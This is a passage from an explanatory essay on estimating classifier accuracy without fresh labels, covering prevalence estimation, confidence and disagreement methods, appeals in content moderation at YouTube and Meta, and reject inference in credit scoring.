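The formula assumes that the model still flags the same share of each category as when someone last measured it. Lipton and colleagues derive this from label shift, because if pneumonia still looks the same, the model will catch the same share of cases. The formula therefore treats any change in the flagged share as a change in prevalence. When the war multiplies the news reports, the formula will still give a prevalence of 20%, twice the true figure.

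*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) compared methods of estimating prevalence under label shift and covariate shift. The best methods for one kind of shift were among the worst for the other. Under covariate shift, counting the flags without correction tended to beat corrections designed for label shift. A correction can therefore make an estimate worse, and an engineer without labels may not know which kind of shift has occurred.

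### Estimating accuracy from confidence and disagreement

Other methods try to estimate the model's accuracy directly. The simplest averages the confidence that most classifiers attach to each answer, so a model that is 85% confident on average is expected to be 85% accurate. But many models are overconfident, especially on unfamiliar data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses a threshold instead. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 old labelled cases. The analyst finds the confidence level that 900 of those cases exceed, perhaps 0.7. If only 820 of 1,000 new cases exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

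This simple method did well in many tests. On new versions of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, its estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. On a collection of online comments, which is closer to moderation, the error was 7.1 points. The largest errors came when a known class contained new kinds of member, such as unfamiliar types of animal. In those tests the average error was between 7 and 18 points, depending on the dataset, which is too large for a platform to reliably notice a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%.

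The later paper *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) corrects overconfidence separately for each class, since a model may be much more overconfident about rare classes than about common ones. In Moreo's tests, a method based on the change in average confidence predicted accuracy well under both covariate shift and label shift. But it had learned how confidence relates to accuracy from simulated examples of the same kind of shift, and a real operator may not know which kind to simulate.

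Disagreement between models may also signal drift. In the simplest version, engineers train two models on the same data from different random starting points. If the two disagree on 12% of new cases, the engineers estimate that each is wrong on about 12%. Garg and colleagues found this less reliable than their threshold, with an error of 16.7 points on the online comments. Two models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes, which this method misses.

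In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) use disagreement to raise an alarm rather than to estimate accuracy. Their method generates many slight variants of a model and records the largest disagreement between any variant and the original on normal data. If the largest disagreement on a new batch is unusually high, the method raises an alarm. They tested it on a model that predicted whether hospital patients would die within 14 days. The model was trained on records from before 2018 and lost little accuracy on later records, and the method rarely raised a false alarm. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data that included patients of other ages, accuracy fell and the method detected the change.

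It was less dependable on small batches. With 50 cases from a heart disease dataset, it detected a known decline 69% of the time on average, but the standard deviation across ten repetitions was 33 percentage points. Its guarantees also depend on assumptions about how the data have changed.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) describes a method in which a second language model scores the first model's answer without writing its own. On tests of knowledge and mathematics, this detected errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did. The improvement matters most when a model is confident but wrong.

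But separate models can also share errors. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, asked GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from finance exams and company accounts, and repeated each question in altered forms, for example with the options reordered or the text translated. Keeping only the consistent answers would have cut the error rate by about a third. Yet 60% of all wrong answers were highly consistent and would have passed this filter, and for most of these, the model gave the same wrong answer every time. The two models, from different companies, shared 159 of these consistent errors, about 3.5 times as many as expected by chance.

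Agreement is an even weaker guide where the label is a matter of judgement. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) describes images on which several models confidently agree but human annotators are divided. No rule based on the models' confidence would send these images to a person.

Better engineering can reduce these errors, but it cannot remove the need for an assumption. Garg and colleagues prove that the old labelled data and the new inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if a further assumption fixes P(*Y* given *X*) for that data. In the coughing example, if the share of patients who cough rises from 5% to 7%, there may be a pneumonia outbreak, or the clinic may be attracting more people with coughs, who are no likelier to have pneumonia than earlier patients with coughs. A model that never diagnoses pneumonia would be wrong about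 5% of patients in the outbreak and about 0.1% otherwise. Any method that uses only data on coughs from the new patients must give the same accuracy estimate in both cases.

Leest and colleagues observed the same problem in practice when they estimated the F1 score of a model that predicts which users will cancel a music subscription. One estimator, importance weighting, gives more weight to previously labelled users who resemble current ones, an approach that is right if the users have changed. Another, optimal transport, assumes the users are the same and only their records have changed.

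| What had changed | Error if one assumes no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| More users with low activity | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A database fault set half the activity records to zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator was accurate when its assumption held, but when both changes happened together, each did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. Leest and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the data pipeline, so that engineers know which records are faulty and can reproduce the fault on old labelled data. This is good advice for database faults, but engineers can't tell from a pipeline log that the same listening habits now mean something different.

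### Appeals, complaints and overrides

People affected by a decision may know something about the correct label that the inputs don't contain, so their reactions can reveal concept drift. None of the methods above can do this on their own. Solozobov notes that the payments company Stripe uses customers' disputes as an early sign that a fraud model is getting worse.

Labels from disputes arrive late, but bias is a bigger problem than the delay. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that an estimate from the available labels is biased if the delay, or which labels arrive, depends on the model's decision or the true label. Otherwise, the estimate is only out of date. Whether someone appeals depends on both the decision and the true label, because people appeal against decisions that went against them, and probably more often when they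 think the decision was wrong.

Appeals mostly reveal false positives, because a user whose post is removed may object, but someone whose rule-breaking post stays up has no reason to. Complaints from other people can expose some of these missed violations, but only if someone sees the violation and minds it. Nobody is likely to report an illegal sale in a private group where buyer and seller are both content. A rejected job applicant may suspect a mistake but seldom knows enough about the other candidates to show it. Staff can correct errors in both directions by overriding the model's recommendations. But they need to see the case before the decision takes effect, so overrides stop when the model starts to act alone.

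Even for wrongful removals, the number of successful appeals is the number of wrongful removals multiplied by the share that are successfully appealed. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts a month and a tenth of the affected users appeal and win, which gives 100 reversals. If wrongful removals double to 2,000 and that share falls to a twentieth, there are still 100 reversals. The share could fall because earlier appeals failed, because the form got longer, or because the users most often affected have left. As with the flagged share, one observed number depends on two unknown ones.

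The success rate of appeals doesn't reliably show drift, because it also depends on who appeals. If users with doubtful cases give up first, a larger proportion of the remaining appeals will succeed even though the model is no worse. If users with strong cases leave in frustration, the success rate will fall and the model will seem to have improved. An organised campaign can also flood the system with appeals or complaints about correct decisions.

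Appeals are better for finding individual mistakes than for estimating how many there are. The 210 successful appeals over the Colombian police cartoon were ample evidence that one stored image was wrong, but not of how many others were. A sudden rise in successful appeals is a good reason to investigate. A fall is good news only if reviewers also find fewer errors in a random sample of uncontested decisions.

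## What has happened to measurement in content moderation?

In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent content reviewers home because of the COVID-19 pandemic and left more decisions to software. For several months, both companies had far fewer people to moderate their platforms and measure how well moderation was working.

### What the platforms could measure in 2020

YouTube's software normally sends suspicious videos to reviewers, who clear millions of them every quarter. With few reviewers available, the company could either act only on the flags that people had time to check and miss more violations, or let the software remove videos unchecked and make more mistakes. It chose the second option, as it explains in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). The counts in this table come mostly from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human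 Moderators*, and the rates are calculated from those counts.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Reinstatements | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals per 100 removals | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Successful share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstatements per 1,000 removals | 7 | 14 |

(Tubefilter (2020) puts removals in the first quarter at 6.1 million, but YouTube's own statement that removals more than doubled fits the lower number.)

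Creators appealed against about the same share of removals as before but won twice as often, which is good evidence that accuracy fell. The size of the fall is much harder to estimate. YouTube reversed 1.4% of the spring removals, so at least that many were wrong. If the removals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about half of all the spring removals were wrong. YouTube had also stopped issuing strikes, its penalties against a channel, for most videos that software removed without human review. Creators therefore had less to gain from an appeal, and some probably let a wrongful removal stand.

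YouTube lost reviewers and began removing content more broadly at the same time, so the episode was not a clean test of software against people. For violent extremism and child safety, it knowingly accepted more mistakes. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. The classifiers of 2020 were also much weaker than the language models platforms are now adopting, so the episode is better evidence about measurement than about what AI can do today.

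A count of removals cannot show whether viewers came across fewer bad videos. YouTube measures this with the "violative view rate", the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. According to YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*, the company sends a sample of videos to reviewers, who decide which ones break the rules. The rate was 0.16% to 0.18% at the end of 2020, and BusinessWorld's *YouTube discloses prevalence of rule-breaking videos for first time* reported that it had been steady for six quarters. Doubling the removals had no visible effect on it. Few people may have been likely to watch the extra videos removed, many of those videos may have broken no rule, or the removals may have offset a rise in bad uploads. The view rate can't separate these explanations, but without it YouTube would have had only the removal count,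 which looked like progress.

YouTube began bringing back reviewers that September. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that machines could not be as precise as people, and that the company relied on trained reviewers for nuanced decisions about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation.

Facebook lost more of its measurements. Rosen (2020) wrote in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that the company had prioritized removing harmful posts over some measurement, so it could not calculate the prevalence of nudity or of violent and graphic content. It also couldn't always offer appeals, so the number of appeals fell for a reason unrelated to accuracy. Facebook still reported the statistics that need no labels. It acted on 22.5 million posts for hate speech, up from 9.6 million the quarter before, and its software found 95% of them before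 any user reported them, up from 89%. Neither number shows how many of those posts were hate speech.

Meta took a long time to correct some of its statistics. *Corrections and adjustments*, the company's log of changes to its statistics, notes that after some reviewers returned in September 2020, Meta learned that it had filed some posts about suicide and self-injury under violent and graphic content, and had to revise figures it had already published. Until 2022, its count of appeals also left out users who had objected to a decision when no review was available.

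### Meta's second attempt

The reduction in human review in 2020 was supposed to be temporary, but Meta intends its present one to last. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced a move to large language models over the next few years, with less human review wherever the work is easy to automate. In March 2026 the company said it would cut back on outside vendors such as Accenture, whose staff review posts by hand, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

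In June the Financial Times reported that Meta aims to automate more than 90% of its review workload for specific content formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). Some headlines changed this to 90% of staff, including Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026), although his article is about tasks, half of which AI was already handling. A company that automates 90% of its review tasks may keep more than a tenth of its reviewers for hard cases, appeals and audits. If both percentages refer to the same tasks, the share that people decide would fall from 50% to 10%, which would remove four-fifths of the judgement labels that routine review produces.

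Meta has good reasons to do this. In March, the Oversight Board welcomed AI's potential to spare reviewers some of the psychological harm of the work, give users better explanations, and handle a volume that people and older classifiers cannot. A single model can also apply one reading of a rule everywhere, which is hard for thousands of reviewers in different offices to do. Meta reports that one system found 5,000 attempts a day to steal people's login details that none of its review teams had caught. The harm to reviewers alone would justify automating much of the routine work, even if the AI were no more accurate than they are.

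Language coverage may be the largest gain. Meta's older systems covered about 80 languages, while the new ones cover the languages of 98% of people online. Many users previously had little or no review in their language. But the AI's performance is hardest to check in the newly added languages. Meta probably has few past decisions in them to compare the AI with, and it would have to find and train speakers before it could estimate an error rate.

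Meta said in March that people would make the final decision on appeals against mistaken bans. But in July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that the only way to appeal was often through more AI. In September, a former Meta trainer told the Irish Examiner that human reviewers remained essential (Burne, 2026, *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe*).

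On 25 November the Guardian published accounts from Meta employees, who described "skeleton teams", automated systems that miss nuance (particularly outside English), and users who now find it harder to get a mistake fixed. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays that some teams have two-thirds or half of their former staff, whereas *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), another summary of the same story, says they have lost half or two-thirds. It adds that the group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026.

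That is about six times the earlier monthly rate. The increase should worry Meta, but it isn't an error rate, because the group can count only the takedowns it hears about. The count may have risen because the group became better known, or because the year's elections brought more attempts to silence political accounts. Employees see many failures and are well placed to explain them, but they depend on their employer's measurements for an overview.

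### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes than whom?

Meta replied to the Guardian that, in its latest tests, the new systems on average made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more actual violations. These gains are far smaller than the cut of over 60% in mistakes that Meta reported for adult sexual solicitation in March. The smaller gains may be more believable because they are averages, not a single showcase result.

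To count the reviewers' mistakes, Meta must have compared their decisions with a separate set of labels that it treated as ground truth. These labels most likely came from its most experienced reviewers, whose decisions it compares with those of each new system before deployment. The statement does not describe the labels or give the number of posts, the languages or the reviewers' error rate.

A few errors in the ground truth could change whether the AI or the human reviewers appear more accurate. Suppose reviewers made 100 mistakes on 1,000 test posts and the AI made 87, which is 13% fewer. Now suppose the experts mislabelled 7 of those posts, and that on each one the AI gave the experts' wrong answer while the reviewers got it right. Correcting those labels leaves the reviewers with 93 mistakes and the AI with 94. Expert errors would usually be more mixed than this, but the pattern is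 plausible for a model that learned from the same experts' decisions.

Meta and its critics could also both be right, because Meta's claim is only about the average. Suppose people make mistakes on 10% of posts in every language, while the AI makes mistakes on 8% of English posts and 15% of posts in other languages. If English posts make up 90% of the test, the AI's overall error rate is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 15% = 8.7%, which is 13% lower than the rate for people. But an employee who handles complaints in one of the other languages would see 50% more mistakes than before.

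Meta can update the AI half of this comparison more easily than the human half. As the rules and the posts change, experts can label a new test set and the company can score its latest AI against it. Meta's plan to strengthen its specialist team would help with this. To update the human half, Meta needs ordinary reviewers who work without AI on ordinary posts. If the remaining staff see only the difficult cases, their error rate will look bad next to that of a system that also handles the easy ones. A platform could avoid this by paying a small panel to keep reviewing a random selection of posts without AI.

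Whether a human baseline is worth the money depends on its use. A platform can tell that its AI is getting worse from a good test set, without knowing how a person would have done. It needs the human baseline to decide whether to bring people back, for instance in one language or during a war. YouTube could make that decision in 2020 because it still had reviewers to compare its software with. If Meta lets its baseline lapse, any later claim of "fewer mistakes than humans" will rest on a comparison with the reviewers and rules of 2026.

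### Two published measures and the people behind them

Outsiders can follow two of Meta's measures over time. One is precision, which Meta estimates by having people relabel a sample of removed posts. The company first published global precision figures in late 2025, reporting more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

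Meta also presents the same mistakes more flatteringly, as less than 0.1% of all content. Both descriptions are accurate, since the company removes less than 1% of what people post and about a tenth of those removals are wrong. The one-in-ten error rate will matter more to a person whose post has been removed.

Overall precision can barely change even when precision in a small category falls sharply. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company removes hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter but fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement, so it measures precision separately for each category before adding up the wrongful removals. Suppose a platform removes 300 million pieces of spam with 95% precision and 8 million posts for incitement with 75% precision. Then 15 million of the spam removals and 2 million of the incitement removals are wrong, and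 overall precision is 291/308, or 94.5%. If precision for incitement falls to 50%, the platform wrongly removes 4 million posts for incitement instead of 2 million, many of them perhaps political, but overall precision only falls to 93.8%.

Precision covers only what a platform removed, so the violations it missed are measured by prevalence instead. Facebook (2019) described estimating prevalence by sampling the content people see and labelling the sample to find how much of it should not be there. The company compared this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air.

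Measuring prevalence takes far more labels than measuring precision because violations are so rare. With simple random sampling, a platform needs about 2,300 labels to place its precision between 98% and 99% with 95% confidence, but about 380,000 to place prevalence between 0.09% and 0.11%. Nearly all of those 380,000 labels will be for harmless posts. Platforms can reduce the number by sampling risky posts more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, as Pinterest does. Even so, a company would understandably want a model to do the labelling.

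The labellers also have a large influence on the result. Meta has repeatedly reported changes in prevalence and given its reasons for them:

| Period | Category | Measured prevalence | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2024 | Violent and graphic content, Facebook | Rose | Better training of labellers |
| July to September 2025 | Nudity and violent content, both platforms; bullying, Facebook | Rose | Largely reviewer training and new workflows |
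| October to December 2025 | Nudity, Instagram | From 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% | Reviewer training and new workflows |
| October to December 2025 | Violent and graphic content, Facebook | From 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| April to June 2026 | Nudity, Facebook | From 0.10–0.11% (late 2025) to 0.07–0.08% | Language models that closed gaps in enforcement |
| April to June 2026 | Violent and graphic content, Facebook | From 0.15–0.16% (late 2025) to 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

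Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes the first of these increases to labellers becoming better at recognising violating content, not to there being more of it. That is plausible, and the effect can be large. The formula for a classifier's flagged share applies to human labellers too.

Suppose 0.10% of views on Instagram really went to posts that broke the nudity rule. Labellers who recognised 65% of those views and wrongly flagged no others would report 0.065%. If training then let them recognise all of them, they would report 0.10%, an increase about as large as the one Meta published. If this is what happened, the earlier figures were too low by about a third.

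But labelling errors could have caused the same increase. If true prevalence was 0.065% all along, and the new training led labellers to mark 35 harmless views in every 100,000 as harmful, measured prevalence would also rise to 0.10%, and the new figure would be wrong. To find out which explanation is right, Meta could have experts label some of the disputed posts. To keep its figures comparable, it could have the newly trained staff relabel part of an old sample.

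Replacing the labellers with a model is a bigger change than retraining them. In March, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) said the company was using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The overview of the next enforcement report gives new figures for prevalence and precision but does not mention who or what labelled the samples. Meta's most recent description of its precision measure, from December 2025, still refers to people.

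This makes the fall in nudity on Facebook hard to interpret. Meta credits language models with finding more of it, and that may well be true. But if a model also labelled the sample for the first time, part of the fall could come from the model missing nudity that people would have labelled. The same report shows a rise in violent content, so the new method, if Meta used it, did not lower every number. If people and the model both labelled the same sample for a quarter, the results would show whether the change in labelling contributed to the fall.

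The risk is greatest when the labelling model resembles the one that enforces the rules. Suppose 80 of every 100,000 views go to violating posts, 60 of them to posts the enforcing model missed because it misunderstands a new slang term. A labelling model that also misunderstands the term would count those 60 views as harmless, and the measured prevalence would be 0.02% instead of 0.08%. As more users adopted the term, views of violating posts would rise while the published prevalence stayed the same.

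### Workers, regulators and the Oversight Board

TikTok has made similar cuts. In 2025 it set out to shrink its trust and safety teams in Berlin and London and to rely more on AI and on staff elsewhere. Moderators in Berlin went on strike, protesting that they had trained the machines meant to replace them. In Britain the Communication Workers Union called the AI immature and warned that the cuts would put users at risk. TikTok pointed to the large share of removals that its software already made. That share measures how much of the work the software does, not how often it is right. The union had an interest in protecting the jobs, but its members were also among the people best able to find the software's mistakes.

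The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose some of the information missing from these disputes. They must report how they use automation in moderation, with indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. The largest platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language and report the number and qualifications of their human moderators for each. Readers can therefore compare cuts to a platform's Dutch or Bulgarian reviewers with the error rate it reports for that language, which they could not do with a global average. The Act does not require these language-specific figures for Burmese, a language in which Facebook was already expanding automated enforcement in 2020.

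These error rates still depend on who or what labelled the sample. The Act gives more protection to labels that come from disputes. Platforms must have qualified staff supervise decisions on users' complaints and may not leave those decisions to software alone. Users can also take a dispute to a certified body outside the company. These checks matter because a second model with the same errors as the first might have upheld every removal of the Colombian police cartoon.

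The Oversight Board responded to Meta's March announcement by calling for independent oversight during the transition and for data that would let others judge performance. It also warned that language models have biases, invent things, and struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. On 1 October it opened an inquiry, described in its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board is asking for evidence on how these systems compare with human reviewers and older classifiers, when a case should go to a person, and how to test and audit the systems.

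The Board has had early access to Meta's new system, which lets it ask better questions than an outsider could, but because that access is confidential, the public will have to take some of the answers on trust. A more convincing audit would start from a random sample of the system's decisions in several languages, including posts it left up. People chosen by the Board would label the sample without seeing what the AI had decided, and the Board would publish the error rates by language and type of violation. Readers could then compare Meta's 13% with a figure based on labels that Meta did not supply.

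## How do lenders learn about applicants they refuse?

New reviewers can relabel the content a platform removed, but they can't do the same for applicants a lender refused, because a loan that was never made has no repayment record. Lenders have worked around this problem for decades. When a US bank regulator issued guidance on examining credit-scoring models in 1997, statisticians were already arguing about how to fill in the missing records.

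### A label that comes late or never

In credit scoring, the label is usually whether a borrower defaults within a set period. The lender in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) had a default rate of 15.2% over twelve months. In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues studied Monedo's small loans in Spain and counted a loan as bad if the borrower fell behind on payments for at least three months in a row.

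If the label is whether a borrower defaults within twelve months, a lender that adopts a new model in January must wait until the end of the following January to know how all of that month's loans turned out. Defaults are also labeled sooner than good loans. Suppose 1,000 loans are six months old and 60 borrowers have defaulted. The other 940 could still default, so they have no label yet, and a lender that trained only on labeled loans would see only defaults. The lender can compare the 6% default rate so far with the rate for earlier loans at the same age, which gives some warning but not the final rate.

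A lender gets no repayment label for an applicant it refuses. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from Lending Club, an online lender, which funded 53,367 of 390,644 applications. None of the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660 got a loan, so the lender had no repayment records for a range of scores that covered 46% of its applicants. The application records are also hard to compare, because the file shows the amount refused applicants asked for, but for borrowers it may show a smaller amount set by the credit department.

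### Ways to fill the gap

Reject inference methods differ mainly in what they assume about the missing outcomes. The crudest method labels every refused applicant as a defaulter. A more common approach fits a model to the approved applicants, uses it to predict which refused applicants would default, and adds those predictions to the training data as labels. This assumes that people with the same file default at the same rate whether or not the lender approved them, and that the model's patterns also hold for kinds of applicants the lender never approved. A variant called parcelling lets the lender assume that refused applicants are riskier than approved ones with the same score. The lender has to choose how much riskier, and it can't confirm that choice from its own repayment records.

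Reweighting gives more weight to approved applicants who resemble refused ones, without adding any labels. It relies on the same assumption as the earlier estimate of 5.8% for 1,000 loan applicants. That estimate in effect counted each approved person with an irregular income twice, because the model had approved only half of that group.

Reweighting also needs enough approved applicants of every kind. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, examined 9,780 applications to a German bank that had approved 63.4% of its existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones. In the weighted data, one approved applicant represented 307 people. After weighting, the bank's 4,000 approved applicants carried about as much information as 342 equally weighted ones. Leaving out new customers would largely solve this problem, but the bank most needs to learn about them.

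Selection models are meant to account for reasons for approval or refusal that aren't in the applicant's file. The best-known kind, named after the economist James Heckman, links an equation for approval to an equation for default. If people who were unlikely to be approved got a loan anyway and then defaulted less often than their files suggested, the model treats this as evidence that the lender saw something good in them, and that refused applicants with the same files are probably riskier. The calculation depends on an assumed statistical distribution for these unrecorded factors, usually a normal one.

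Another kind of selection model needs a "shadow variable", a characteristic that predicts default but had no separate influence on approval. Bücker proves that a lender's own scorecard tends to rule out such a variable. A scorecard that predicts default as well as it can will use any characteristic that helps, so that characteristic will affect approval. The main exception is a characteristic whose relationship to default the scorecard can't represent, such as one where very small and very large values both mean high risk but the scorecard only allows straight lines.

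Bücker co-wrote a 2013 study of the same German bank. The study used the number of months applicants had lived at their current address, because it had almost no influence on approval. His new analysis finds that it hardly predicted default either. The 2013 model estimated that the odds of approval were 939 times higher for an applicant who would repay than for an otherwise similar one who would default. On reanalysis, the data were compatible with a ratio anywhere from about 1.6 to 630,000.

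The Heckman model is of little use to a lender that has automated every decision, because it is designed to correct for unrecorded human judgement. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, it did better than their own method only when staff overrode more than 20% of the scorecard's decisions for reasons not recorded in the applicant's file.

Lenders can also check credit bureau records, which may show whether a refused applicant repaid a loan from a competitor. This is better evidence than a prediction, but the lender has to assume that the applicant would have treated the refused loan the same way, even if the competitor charged a different rate or lent a different amount. The lender also has to assume that refused applicants who found another loan resemble those who didn't. People whom every lender refuses still have no label, and there may be more of them if competing lenders adopt similar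 models.

In *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993), the statisticians Hand and Henley reviewed such methods and argued that reject inference was unlikely in principle to improve a model. Suppose a model predicts that 12% of a refused group would default. If the lender adds 100 of these people to its training data as 12 defaults and 88 repayments, the retrained model will still predict about 12%, even if the true rate is 40%, and the forecast will appear to rest on 100 more cases. The lender can correct the forecast only with an assumption or a new source of information.

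Researchers still disagree about whether reject inference helps. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract, some attribute any benefit to chance, while others find moderate improvements. Settling the question for a particular lender requires knowing whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### Lenders that approved people they would normally refuse

*Sample selection bias in credit scoring models* (Banasik, Crook and Thomas, 2003) used repayment records for nearly all of a lender's applicants, including those a normal policy would refuse. It compared a model trained only on applicants the lender would have accepted with one trained on a sample of all applicants. The second model had only a modest advantage. Since even real labels for the refused applicants helped so little, no method of guessing those labels could have helped much at that lender. *Reject Inference,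 Augmentation and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2007) found that reweighting accepted applicants made predictions worse.

A lender that refuses most applicants may have more to gain. Monedo, for example, had historically approved between 20% and 40% of applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues had Monedo's ordinary loan records and a sample of 1,967 applicants it had approved at random. In the random sample, 66% of loans were not repaid on time, compared with 39% of ordinary loans. If those figures are typical, between 73% and 84% of the people Monedo normally refused would have failed to repay on time.

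The researchers trained models on the ordinary records, correcting for refused applicants in various ways, and used the random sample only for testing. The table shows selected results, and its last column gives the share of bad loans if the lender approved the safest 20% to 40% of applicants. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

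| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Bad loans among approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label them by credit-bureau score | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Label them by the model's own predictions | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Heckman model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Label only selected refused applicants | 0.817 | 22.1% |

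Labelling every refused applicant as bad did the most harm, although the label would have been right for about three-quarters of them or more. A model trained on those labels partly learns to repeat the old refusals, including the mistaken ones. Most of the other corrections made little difference.

The last row is Kozodoi and colleagues' own method. It leaves out refused applicants who are very unlike the approved ones, because predictions about them are unreliable, and those who are very similar, because they add little. A simple model then labels the remaining cases it predicts with the most confidence, and a more powerful model trains on the result. At Monedo, this led to about 18 fewer bad loans in every 1,000, a useful improvement that still leaves 221. *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (2025) similarly labels only refused applicants close to the approved ones.

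Testing benefited much more than training. When the researchers tested a model only on approved applicants, their estimate of its AUC was typically off by 0.12, more than six times the gain from the best training correction. They reduced the error to 0.01 by including refused applicants with random labels, drawn according to the old scorecard's default probabilities, and averaging the results over many draws. On the loan terms they assumed, better training raised the return by up to 2.1 cents per dollar lent, and better testing by up to 5.7 cents. This method relies on the old scores being roughly right about refused applicants, and the random sample showed that they were good enough at Monedo.

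The same loan terms allow a rough estimate of what the random sample cost. With an average loan of $375, interest of 17.33% and half of the debt lost on default, a good loan earns $65 and a bad one loses $155, a difference of $220. The share of bad loans was 27 percentage points higher in the random sample than among ordinary loans, so each random approval cost about $59 more than an ordinary one, or about $117,000 for all 1,967 loans. The researchers estimated that their training method would earn an extra $2.97 per loan, so a lender would need about 39,000 loans to recover the cost. A large lender making small loans could afford this, but a mortgage lender would risk far more money on each random approval.

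A much smaller experiment may be enough to spot a problem. In *The Illusion of Improvement*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) repeatedly retrained models on the borrowers whom earlier versions had approved. Accuracy rose while the share of defaulters the models caught (recall) collapsed. This can happen because a stricter lender has fewer defaulters among its borrowers, and a model that predicts repayment for everyone looks more accurate as defaults become rarer.

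In their experiments on three sets of loan data, approving 2% to 5% of refused applicants was enough to show how serious the problem was, at almost no cost. But such experiments need known outcomes, so a real lender had presumably already given credit to the "refused" applicants. The Monedo figures suggest that approving people a lender would actually refuse can cost a good deal more.

The cost also depends on which applicants the lender chooses. Blattner and Nelson (2021) estimated in *How Costly is Noise?* that borrowers who only just qualified defaulted between 1 and 6 percentage points more often than the average borrower in their group. Lending to people just below the cut-off is therefore probably much cheaper than lending to a random sample, but it won't show whether the model is right about people far below it.

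### Underwriters against models

A lender that still employs underwriters, the staff who assess applications, can compare them directly with a model. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 140,000 car loan applications to human underwriters or software. The loans that software underwrote earned 10.2% more profit and had a default rate 6.8% lower in relative terms, so a rate of 10% would fall to about 9.3%.

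The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that the human underwriters did about as well as the software on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complicated ones. One might expect the opposite if people are most useful in hard cases. The gap was also wider around thresholds where underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's, so poor incentives may explain part of the result.

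Because applicants in the two arms were alike on average, comparison with the human arm showed which loans people handled worse, and by how much. It didn't remove the delay in the labels, since many of the loans were still running and Jansen and colleagues had to estimate their eventual defaults from 15 years of earlier loans. It also didn't show what would have happened to applicants who would have been refused in both arms.

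A lender that no longer has human underwriters can compare its software only with their past results, and other things may have changed since. In *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009) studied a car lender's switch to automated scoring and found that it appeared to raise profits by about $1,000 per loan. The gain came about equally from screening out risky borrowers and from offering more generous loans to safer ones.

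People may add more when they work with a model than when they compete with one. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes an experiment with lenders that made monthly credit decisions using machine-generated scores. A randomly chosen half received a slider that let them adjust the score. According to Sutherland's summary in *Technology is changing lending* (2021), late payments fell more and sales orders were larger after lenders used the slider to depart from the recommended credit line.

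These findings are compatible with those on car loans, because the slider kept the model's advice and let people add what they knew. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that loan officers at a small-business lender increased the profit from an AI's recommendations by more when decisions used more "soft" information, which is hard to enter on a form. Officers may also need encouragement to use their own judgement. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made fairer and more accurate decisions when urged to question the AI's advice.

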